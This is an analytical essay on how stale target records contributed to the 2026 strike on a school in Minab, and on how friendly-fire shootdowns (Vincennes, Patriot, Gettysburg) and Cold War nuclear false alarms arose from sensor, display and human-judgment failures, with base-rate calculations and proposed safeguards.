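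No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning, so even a full team might not have seen the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. They include mapping the civilians around a target, which requires someone to look at the area without starting from the target's label. A review would therefore plausibly have found the school, though Bloomberg's reporters say it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts.

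CNN's report in July, as summarized by Straight Arrow News, puts more of the responsibility on commanders. The targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian target records were outdated and needed review. Three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

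This account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which staff were relying on Maven to flag stale data. Both could be true if the databases held a warning that Maven did not display, or if commanders and staff were looking at different screens. The Minab record itself may not have carried a warning, since CNN's sources spoke of "some" records. If commanders never saw a warning, a better display might have saved the school, but if they saw one and approved the strike anyway, the system needed a rule that stopped them.

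### The UN finding and the unpublished investigation

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court would apply. The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, calls this intentional targeting. The mission found that US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, but did not find that they knew it was a school. The same report also accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so the mission can't easily be dismissed as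 partial to Iran.

Recklessness depends on what the people responsible knew. The mission's finding would have far stronger support if commanders approved the Minab record despite a warning that it was outdated than if the warning was lost in an unconnected tool. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the mission wrote that the United States had relied on information about a senior Iranian commander at the site, but Bloomberg's sources do not mention this. A commander's location quickly goes out of date, so if Ynet's summary is accurate, the old label cannot be the only cause.

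President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said nobody had attacked a girls' school intentionally, and in July he said it might never be possible to say what had happened. A preliminary military review had already concluded in March that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. A senior administration official said that the United States "does not target civilians", which does not address the mission's charge of recklessness.

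As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published its own report. An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted it in April. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that top Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing in October, so the 30 days might not start for some time. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings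 in the United States and four European countries.

### How fusion hides the age of a record

Suppose a system merges three facts about a building into one entry. Satellite imagery confirmed its coordinates last week, a drone image showed it intact yesterday, and an analyst classified it as a naval facility ten years ago. If the screen shows only "updated yesterday", which is accurate just for the drone image, an operator could easily mistake the ten-year-old classification for a current one. Public accounts do not describe what Maven displayed for Minab, but any system that merges sources can mislead in this way.

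Having many inputs does not protect a system against an outdated record. It may have 150 inputs, but only one that indicates what a building is used for. The others can confirm that the building exists, that it has a roof and that vehicles come and go, which would be equally true of a school or a naval office. An operator may still assume that a detailed entry is better supported than a sparse one.

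Software that follows moving objects usually deals with age automatically. When the radar returns stop, the estimated position of an aircraft becomes less certain every second, and the software eventually drops the track. The purpose of a building changes too slowly for anyone to notice the uncertainty growing, but it does grow. If a fraction c of sites changes use each year, the share of records still correct after t years is

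(1 − c)^t

provided that nobody updates them and no site changes back. Take an invented rate of one site in 200 per year (c = 0.005) and a list of 1,000 records that are all seven years old. About 34 of them would be wrong. A spot check of 20 records would have roughly an even chance of finding no errors at all, so a commander could check a sample, find nothing and approve a list with dozens of errors in it.

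### What could have stopped the strike

The easiest change is to show a date beside each fact instead of one date for the whole entry. The date should record when somebody last confirmed the fact, because copying a record into a new database can make it look recent. An operator would then have seen that the classification was years older than the imagery. But CNN's account suggests that some commanders already knew the records were old, so they would have learned nothing new from a date.

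A stricter system would block any target whose classification had passed an age limit until someone reviewed it again. The quality of that review matters more than the limit. People reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its label, and if each review had renewed the classification's date, the wrong label would have looked newer every time. A reviewer should have to examine a recent image, preferably before seeing the old label, and record the building's current use.

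Updating old target records takes a lot of work. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand of them and needed more than a year to update the critical information. For Syria in the mid-2010s, where some data was 10 or 20 years old, staff worked double shifts and weekends. A military can do this work in peacetime for countries it has plans to attack, but not in the last days before an attack, and it can leave out any target whose record it has not yet checked. In Iran, that would have meant fewer strikes on the first day, a real military disadvantage because the planners hoped to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond.

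Linking the databases would have given the people choosing targets access to the 2019 remark, but they could have overlooked it among 150 inputs as easily as in a separate tool. The link would have worked better with a rule that blocked a target until a named person had resolved every remark about the site's purpose.

Someone could also have had the power to veto a target. A civilian-harm specialist would have had a reason to look for the school, unlike an officer under orders to fill the list, who would have had a reason to approve the target. The specialist would also have needed time. If Centcom's one remaining team member had spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would have taken 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

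Software could reduce that load. Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing records with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person, and the Pentagon introduced an AI effort along these lines in June. Public maps would provide an independent check because they do not take their labels from MIDB. The check would need testing because maps can be incomplete, and an adversary who knew about it could label a barracks as a school.

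Palantir has added checks of its own since the strike. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the checks had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many records the software has examined, how many of its warnings were right or how many errors it has missed. It is also not public whether the checks can read remarks in the separate tools that analysts use, where the note about the Minab school had been since 2019.

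## Aircraft mistaken for threats: Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg

An air-defense crew usually has a few minutes, and sometimes only one, to decide what an approaching aircraft is, whereas staff had about seven years to correct the record of the school in Minab. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet returning to its carrier.

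The software in these cases followed rules that engineers had written, and people misread or misjudged some of what it displayed. None of the cases involved a modern learned model, so none of the misreadings was a hallucination.

### From radar echo to "hostile"

An air-defense system builds a track from successive radar echoes and gives it a number. The crew then knows the object's position, course, speed and altitude, but not whose it is.

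To check whether an aircraft is friendly, the ship or battery sends a radio query, which a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. Airliners reply with a four-digit civilian code. Military aircraft can also send other codes, including an encrypted one (Mode 4, or the newer Mode 5). The military calls this system Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), but it can only identify friends. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence could mean an enemy, a broken transponder, a wrong code or a fault in the equipment that sent the query.

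The chance that a silent track is a missile depends on the base rate of missiles. Suppose a ship sees 1,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, missiles never reply to IFF, and friendly transponders fail 5% of the time. Fifty of the friendly aircraft will be silent, so a silent track is still 50 times as likely to be a friend as a missile. If the ship's own IFF receiver is down, all 1,000 will appear silent, and the crew can't use silence to distinguish friends from missiles.

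Crews also use the flight profile, since an airliner climbs steadily along a known route and an attacking aircraft may descend towards the ship. They can listen for a fighter's radar signals. Data links add reports from other units. Friendly aircraft broadcast their position and identity over Link 16, the main network of US and allied forces. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) pools radar measurements from several ships and aircraft.

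Rules turn this evidence into a label such as "friend", "hostile" or "unknown". "Unknown" only means that the evidence is inconclusive, but a crew under attack may still treat an unknown track as hostile by elimination, particularly if it believes that all friendly aircraft have landed.

Other rules govern when US crews may fire. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits them to tracks they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" forbids firing except in self-defense or on a direct order. The engagement mode is set separately. In manual mode, a person chooses the target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the software proposes a target that a person must approve, and in automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it. If a distracted crew does nothing, the system will therefore not launch a missile in semi-automatic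 mode but may launch one in automatic mode.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report for the US military, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), drew on data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The data show that the aircraft was on a normal commercial route, was sending a civilian code and had climbed continuously since takeoff. It was at about 12,000 feet and flying at about 380 knots when the crew fired. People in the combat information center, where the crew watches the tracks, were reporting that it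 was descending and speeding up. Later that day, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the false account to reporters.

The misreading seems to have begun with the transponder. An operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the tapes contain no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the operator had left the console's query window on Bandar Abbas airport after the airliner flew on, and so picked up a military aircraft there. Once some of the crew were convinced they were watching an F-14, they appear to have unconsciously distorted later data to fit, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

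This was not automation bias in the usual sense. Aegis had the altitude right, and the crew would have done better to believe it.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship radioed ten warnings, but seven went out on a military distress channel that the airliner could not receive. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship and it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals.

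The error was largely human, but the display design made it easier to make. The large screens showed the aircraft's position and course but not its altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator in the middle of a gun battle had to read its altitude on a small display, remember the number and compare it with the next one.

Track numbers may have added to the confusion. Vincennes and Sides had each given the airliner a number, and the software merged the two tracks and kept the number from Sides. According to *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001), the discarded number then went to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data about the wrong aircraft. This would explain the reports of a descent quite well, but the official investigators put more weight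 on stress.

### Two jets that Patriot software classified as missiles

Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Because ballistic missiles arrive so fast, its designers automated much of the work of classifying and engaging them.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the classification criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on many missile types from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met the criteria. The aircraft did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because its transponder had lost power without alerting the crew.

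The battery was also working alone, without a wider picture of the air traffic, because the equipment that would have linked it to its headquarters was still on its way from the United States. The soldiers had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not prepared them to recognize false alarms. They fired, and both airmen died. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

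On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time, the software had generated a false ballistic missile track. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, so that nothing could fire without an order. But the software was still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. When the track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently to prepare for a possible shot, and the software then fired by itself.

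This default-to-hold rule failed within days. The hold depended on the launchers' status, which an officer might change just to save time later. If the engagement mode had been semi-automatic, readying the launchers would not have fired anything.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that IFF had performed poorly, a problem already known from exercises, and that Patriot's operation was too automatic for the conditions. The system's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but almost everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

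### Gettysburg, minute by minute

Gettysburg was far better equipped than Vincennes, with more advanced sensors and the networks and sensor fusion to combine their data with data from other units, as TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out. The ship was also responsible for coordinating air defense for the Harry S. Truman carrier group.

The Navy released its investigation, heavily redacted, in December 2025. Most of the clock times below come from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), by Hope Hodge Seck. They appear to be in Zulu time (UTC), which would put the shots in the early hours of 22 December, local time in the Red Sea.

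| Time, 21 December 2024 | Events |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Truman launches strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. |
| About 6 to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down. |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected with missiles and drones. Commanders give some strike jets a new task, defending the ships. |
| Before 11:25 p.m. | The jets receive orders to return. A new watch takes over in Gettysburg's combat information center, and a helicopter landing restricts the ship's radar coverage. The watch believes that all friendly aircraft have landed, and two jets carry the label "unknown". |
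| 11:25 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at an F/A-18, whose crew ejects. A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols on the supposed missile. Someone calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." |
| By 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at a second F/A-18. The missile passes just behind it. |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | Reports of possible friendly fire spread, but the battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire. |

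Both aviators from the first jet survived. The pilot of the second jet estimated that the missile missed by "one to two plane lengths". Seck reports that the crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official who said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, with reports of more drones in the air. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the group had spent several hours defending itself. The base rate of missiles was therefore much higher than on an ordinary night, although the returning jets were still friendly.

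Gettysburg's systems for identifying friendly aircraft were working poorly. Crew members told investigators that the IFF equipment often displayed old replies, failed to show encrypted ones or did not match replies with the shared CEC tracks, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks. A radar plane that might have filled the gaps had problems with its radar.

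The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, so they could not tell that a missing reply meant almost nothing. A change of watch made this worse because the new operators had not learned of the fault (The Washington Times, 2025). Investigators also blamed the crew's over-reliance on information from the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). Similarly, in the Minab case, some staff assumed that Maven would warn them about old records.

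The Navy report mentions "multiple data points" indicating that the aircraft were friendly. The lawyer's observation was one, although it came too late to save the first jet. Speed may have been another, because a jet coming in to land flies far more slowly than an anti-ship cruise missile. The carrier's crew was also expecting its aircraft back, so somebody on board presumably knew that two had yet to land.

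Gettysburg's crew was poorly prepared to use that knowledge. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of refueling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship had also taken no part in planning the strikes, and members of the watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts these problems first, along with a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

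There is less evidence about fatigue. Investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand the situation, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Business Insider's account, which Ubirata Online reposted, says fatigue may have contributed. Neither article gives hours of sleep or shift lengths, so it's hard to judge how much difference rest would have made.

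Investigators judged that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent" for Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, to fire. This verdict was much harsher than the one on Vincennes, whose captain was not disciplined. But the Gettysburg investigators also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. In Task & Purpose, the retired captain Bradley Martin says superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous.

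Sources disagree about how much the equipment was to blame. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed but also lists the IFF malfunction among the causes, which may be consistent if the fault was in software. TWZ reports that a Navy official said the IFF problem existed "across the board" and not only on cruisers, and that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. Before the report came out, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claimed that CEC was down that night and that a working CEC would have ruled out the mistake. The second claim seems too strong, because the crew had already missed other evidence that the aircraft were friendly.

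The 2026 war with Iran may provide more cases. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The command first blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* says a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. In early December, the US military was examining whether friendly fire had also brought down an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz. An official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* called such near misses "common" there because fighters fly close to the drones and missiles they chase. No investigation of either incident appears to be public, so it is too early to say what the crews saw or which checks failed.

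### What a learned classifier would change

A Patriot engineer could write a rule that labels any track above a certain speed and angle of descent as a missile. A classifier instead learns to tell missiles from aircraft using thousands of labeled tracks. It can combine more features than a person could put into a rule, such as small changes in the radar echo caused by a jet's engines. It might well have distinguished the Tornado from an anti-radiation missile.

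But when such a classifier fails, the cause is harder to find and correct. The British board could read Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad. With a learned model, engineers would have to test many flight paths to find where it goes wrong, then retrain it and check that they had not introduced new errors. Training data is also limited because real attacks are rare. If developers train the model mostly on simulated missiles and peacetime flights, a tanker jet landing during a missile attack may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may still label it with high confidence.

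Better accuracy would not remove the base-rate problem either. With the figures for Iraq, a hypothetical classifier that caught every ballistic missile and mistook only one in 1,000 friendly sorties for a missile would report nine real missiles and about 41 false ones. Crews would still need other evidence to tell them apart.

A classifier also would not repair a broken IFF receiver. If it was trained on data in which friendly aircraft usually reply, it could even turn the fault into a high threat score. It would be more useful if it relied on evidence the crew was not already using, such as the shape of the radar echo, and reported its result separately.

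### The cost of holding fire

On 17 May 1987, about a year before Vincennes fired on the airliner, an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Stark's crew had tracked the jet and radioed it but hadn't fired. Crews in the Gulf knew about the attack, and a captain who waited to be certain about an approaching aircraft risked being hit the same way.

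A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that a missile would kill 37 people if the crew held fire, and that shooting at a friendly aircraft would kill everyone on board. If p is the probability that the track is a missile and N is the number of people on the aircraft it might otherwise be, firing saves lives on average when

p > N / (N + 37)

The threshold is about 5% for a jet with a crew of two and about 89% for an airliner with 290 people. A captain could therefore be right to fire at a track that is very probably a friendly jet, which is hard to reconcile with the view that crews should hold fire until they are sure.

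The calculation leaves out some facts. A ship can use decoys and short-range guns, so a missile may not hit it even if the captain holds fire. Aircrew may survive by ejecting, as the crew of Gettysburg's first target did. Above all, the captain needs a reasonable estimate of p. In the earlier example, a silent track had only about a 2% chance of being a missile, which is too low to justify firing even at a two-seat jet.

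It also assumes that the captain must decide now. A cruise missile that appears 25 kilometers away and flies at 280 meters per second takes about 90 seconds to arrive, and the defending missile needs part of that time to reach it. A fixed delay makes little sense, because waiting 20 seconds may be safe at the start of that period but fatal near the end. The system could instead show the last moment when a shot would still work, and the crew could look for more evidence until then.

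### Comparing the remedies

Under a default-to-hold rule, an unidentified track doesn't become a target just because nobody has objected. The rule would have addressed the Gettysburg error most directly, since the crew treated jets labeled "unknown" as missiles. It probably wouldn't have saved the airliner in 1988, because the Vincennes crew believed it had identified an F-14. "Weapons hold" also allows self-defense, and a crew that believes a missile is coming will use that exception, so the rule needs to define what counts as evidence of an attack.

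One definition requires two separate kinds of evidence, for instance a flight profile that fits a missile and a report of a launch from another ship. Two silent systems would not count, because a fault can silence both. The Vincennes crew thought it had two kinds of evidence, a military code and a descent, but it had misread both, and the first error probably encouraged the second. A crew should therefore have to confirm each item from recorded data, not from what someone has called out. Some real missiles will provide only one kind of evidence in time, so a captain should be able to override the requirement as the last chance to fire approaches.

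Displays that show trends would help with the Vincennes error without taking any of the crew's time. Radar measurements of altitude fluctuate, so comparing two numbers from memory is unreliable. If each reading has a typical error of 300 feet, two readings ten seconds apart give a rate of climb with an error of about 2,500 feet per minute, which is more than the airliner's average climb of roughly 1,700. If software fits a line to readings taken every five seconds for a minute, the error falls to about 270 feet per minute, small enough to show that the aircraft is climbing. The display could then show an upward arrow beside the track.

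A trend display would have helped Gettysburg's crew less, unless they had noticed that the jets were slowing down. They also needed to see the condition of their own equipment. When a jet did not reply, the screen could also have shown that IFF was faulty and when it last worked. If the software can't detect the fault, a sailor has to report it and enter it where the next watch will see it.

Crews that have learned to expect a real missile every time need retraining. If every missile track in an exercise is real, firing quickly is always right, and the crew never practices checking whether a track could be false. Instructors should mix in airliners, returning jets with dead transponders and false tracks generated by software, and count both firing at these and failing to fire at a real missile as errors. But too many false tracks may make crews hesitate when a real missile comes.

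The Navy has introduced 15 training initiatives since the Gettysburg incident, according to TWZ, but it is not public whether they include false tracks of this kind. Ships also need practice with the aircraft they will protect. One strike group official complained to investigators that the two-day joint exercise had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

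## False missile warnings and machine learning in nuclear early warning

A nuclear early-warning system gives a country's leaders at most about half an hour to judge whether hundreds of missiles are on the way. Four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 are fairly well documented in public sources. Test data, a failed chip, sunlight and a research rocket caused them, and none involved a machine-learning model. They are still useful evidence because people had to decide how far to believe a machine's warning of something that had never happened before, as they would with a warning from an AI system.

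### From sensor to leader

Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified American documents, these satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a Soviet attack. Ground radars detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, and the main American ones gave about 15 minutes of warning. An early radar network gave three to seven minutes of warning of a missile launched from a submarine near the US coast.

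The sensors send their data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites and judges whether the launch threatens North America, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's command center opens a conference call with NORAD. During the Cold War, the call also included Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

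Most of these calls were routine. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, puts the total at 1,500 to 2,000 a year in 1979 and 1980, with fewer than 100 about a possible threat to North America. If the threat looked serious, officers could raise the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in commanders up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and set off precautions such as launching airborne command posts. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by 1980. Robert Gates, then a White House staff member and later defense secretary, wrote that a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

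GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five Threat Assessment Conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, none of them prompted by an actual attack. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. This was probably the alarm that made William Odom, a military aide in the White House, "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", a remark recorded in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles for training, and one briefly seemed to be heading for the United States.

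### Test data and a failed chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed Soviet missiles approaching North America, 1,400 of them, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and data on the simulated missiles somehow reached the live warning display. Early press reports blamed a staff member who had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive considers this a distortion. NORAD's commander later conceded that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

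The radars and satellites exposed the error, because none of them had detected a launch. Closer study of the screen would not have revealed it, since the data presumably described a plausible Soviet attack. NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate test site so that nobody would have to test software on the live system.

The best-known story about the false alarm of November 1979 may actually describe the one in June 1980. In Gates's memoir, a 3 a.m. phone call wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He hears of 250 missiles, then of 2,200, and is a minute away from calling the president when a third call reports a false alarm. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski. The Archive dates it to November 1979, but the hour and the missile counts fit June 1980 better.

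That alarm began with a routine check of communication lines. NORAD constantly sent the other command centers test messages with the same layout as an attack warning and zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip worth less than 50 cents failed and began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a SAC screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 of them 18 seconds later. According to a Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, SAC phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28, but false numbers kept appearing. SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles at 2:31, and the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine missiles at 2:37. A little later, a screen listed 220 land-based missiles as having already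 landed.

At 2:40, NORAD assessed the information as false, and according to the Senate report, all the command posts became convinced of this over the next few minutes. At 2:49, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference anyway. Two minutes later, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading. The senators accepted that the duty officer had raised the call to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and sees no good reason why the alarm went on so long.

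The command centers could identify the error because they had direct data from some of the sensors. NORAD's own staff were less able to understand it because they apparently could not see the false numbers being sent out. A display of outgoing messages was added to NORAD's command post only later, as one of the fixes. The staff were telling the other centers that all was clear while their own computer was reporting an attack.

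NORAD then returned its computers to the 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false attack reappeared on 6 June. SAC crews started their engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. GAO lists a Threat Assessment Conference for that day, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, describes a lower-level response.

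The chip may not explain all the false missile counts. One screen briefly showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and another showed six on 6 June, and replacing zeros with twos produces neither number. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and warned that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert. NORAD changed the format of the test messages and added software to check that each outgoing warning matched the incoming data. This provenance check would have caught the twos whatever had produced them, but in 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring.

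### Petrov and the five launches

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow where staff checked such reports. They looked for visual confirmation and found none. Petrov also reasoned that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles, and judged the alarm false.

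The probable cause was sunlight. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) points out that the satellite, the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. But clouds above much of the atmosphere could have reflected the light like mirrors, and the sensors would have registered it as rocket exhaust. This explanation is a reconstruction, not an official finding, but it is consistent with the Soviet Union apparently dedicating another satellite the next year to watching the same fields from a very different angle.

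In the popular account, Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. Chatham House, a London think tank, lists the alarm as a case of "near nuclear use". Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way.

The record of how Soviet forces operated doesn't support so strong a claim. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes several steps between an alarm and a launch:

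1. The command centers above Petrov's probably evaluated the alarm, though the system may have passed a report of a massive launch straight to the General Staff.
2. The General Staff's duty officer set up a call between the political leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything.
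4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide not to.

Petrov could not have launched a missile and probably could not have kept the alarm from his superiors. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", but Podvig later wrote that Petrov reported his assessment to the higher command center. The later account gives him more credit, because an officer who tells his superiors that their new satellites are wrong takes a personal risk. Petrov believed that investigators afterwards tried to make him a scapegoat.

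Even in Podvig's version, the alarm carried some danger, because leaders who believed it could have sent the preliminary command during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. After the 1980 alarms, reporters had asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, and an official could not rule it out. Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews because hardly any Soviet documents on these incidents are available.

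Petrov doubted the alarm because he expected a real attack to involve more than five missiles. That reasoning would not have helped in the American cases, where screens showed hundreds or thousands.

### A research rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. There had been no launch in the three earlier alarms, but this time Russian radar detected a real rocket, which the warning system misclassified as a missile.

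Within minutes, officers could see from the rocket's trajectory that it was heading towards Spitsbergen and away from Russia, so the alarm was false. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar operators. According to one Russian account, it gave the place of the launch but not the time, which depended on the weather. The analyst's remark about the Minab school was likewise correct but unavailable to the people who needed it.

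A single missile did not reassure everyone, though it might have reassured Petrov. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the general on duty may have feared that it would explode at high altitude and disable electronics. Such an explosion could have blinded Russian radar just before the main attack.

President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares such claims with Russian accounts, most of which are less alarming. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the crews at missile bases. Podvig, who rates the danger at three out of ten,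 doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin at all and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day.

Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate the incident, since Russia's army was struggling in Chechnya and talk of the nuclear briefcase reminded the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system also wanted to prove their usefulness, because a rival service was trying to take over the system. It is well established that the radar raised an alarm, but not that Yeltsin nearly launched missiles.

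### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that p is the chance of an attack in a given period, d is the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and f is the chance that it raises a false alarm when there is none. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is

P(attack | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The following numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given period is 1 in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1 in 10,000 periods without an attack. Over a billion periods, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so any one alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being right.

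A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's, but far less if the two share some causes of failure.

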